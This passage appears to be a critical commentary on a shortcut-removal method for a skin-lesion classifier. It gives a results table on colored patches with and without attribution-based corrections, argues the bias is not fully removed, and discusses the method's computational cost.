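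| Correction | Patches on benign lesions, as in training | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The uncorrected network was almost perfect when the patches appeared where it expected them, but it called nearly every lesion malignant when there were no patches. Correcting for presence fixed much of this, and testing only on pictures without patches might have suggested that little of the shortcut remained. In the last column, however, that network recognized only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch beside them, because the patch still counted against "malignant". Correcting for absence as well raised this to 43%, and overall accuracy in that column from 0.41 to 0.59.

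The patches still misled the network, since accuracy in the last column was 22 points lower than on pictures without patches. This contradicts Hesse and colleagues' claim that their strategy successfully removes the bias, which they support by pointing out that a network trained without any patches also scored 0.81 on pictures without them. The gain from correcting for absence is nonetheless convincing, because it also appeared in two other tests. Accuracy with reversed patches rose from 0.56 to 0.60 with a vision transformer, and from 0.46 to 0.64 when only half the training pictures had the bias.

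The extra attribution roughly doubled the computation needed to train with two classes, and training with 1,000 would need far more. For ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues suggest first finding the image regions that activate a neuron least, then computing non-target attributions only for the pictures containing those regions. This narrows the search for missing evidence without requiring researchers to suspect a particular shortcut in advance. The correction for skin lesions did require them to suspect the patch, since it used a mask of the patch in every affected training picture, and the researchers chose λ by testing on pictures without the bias.
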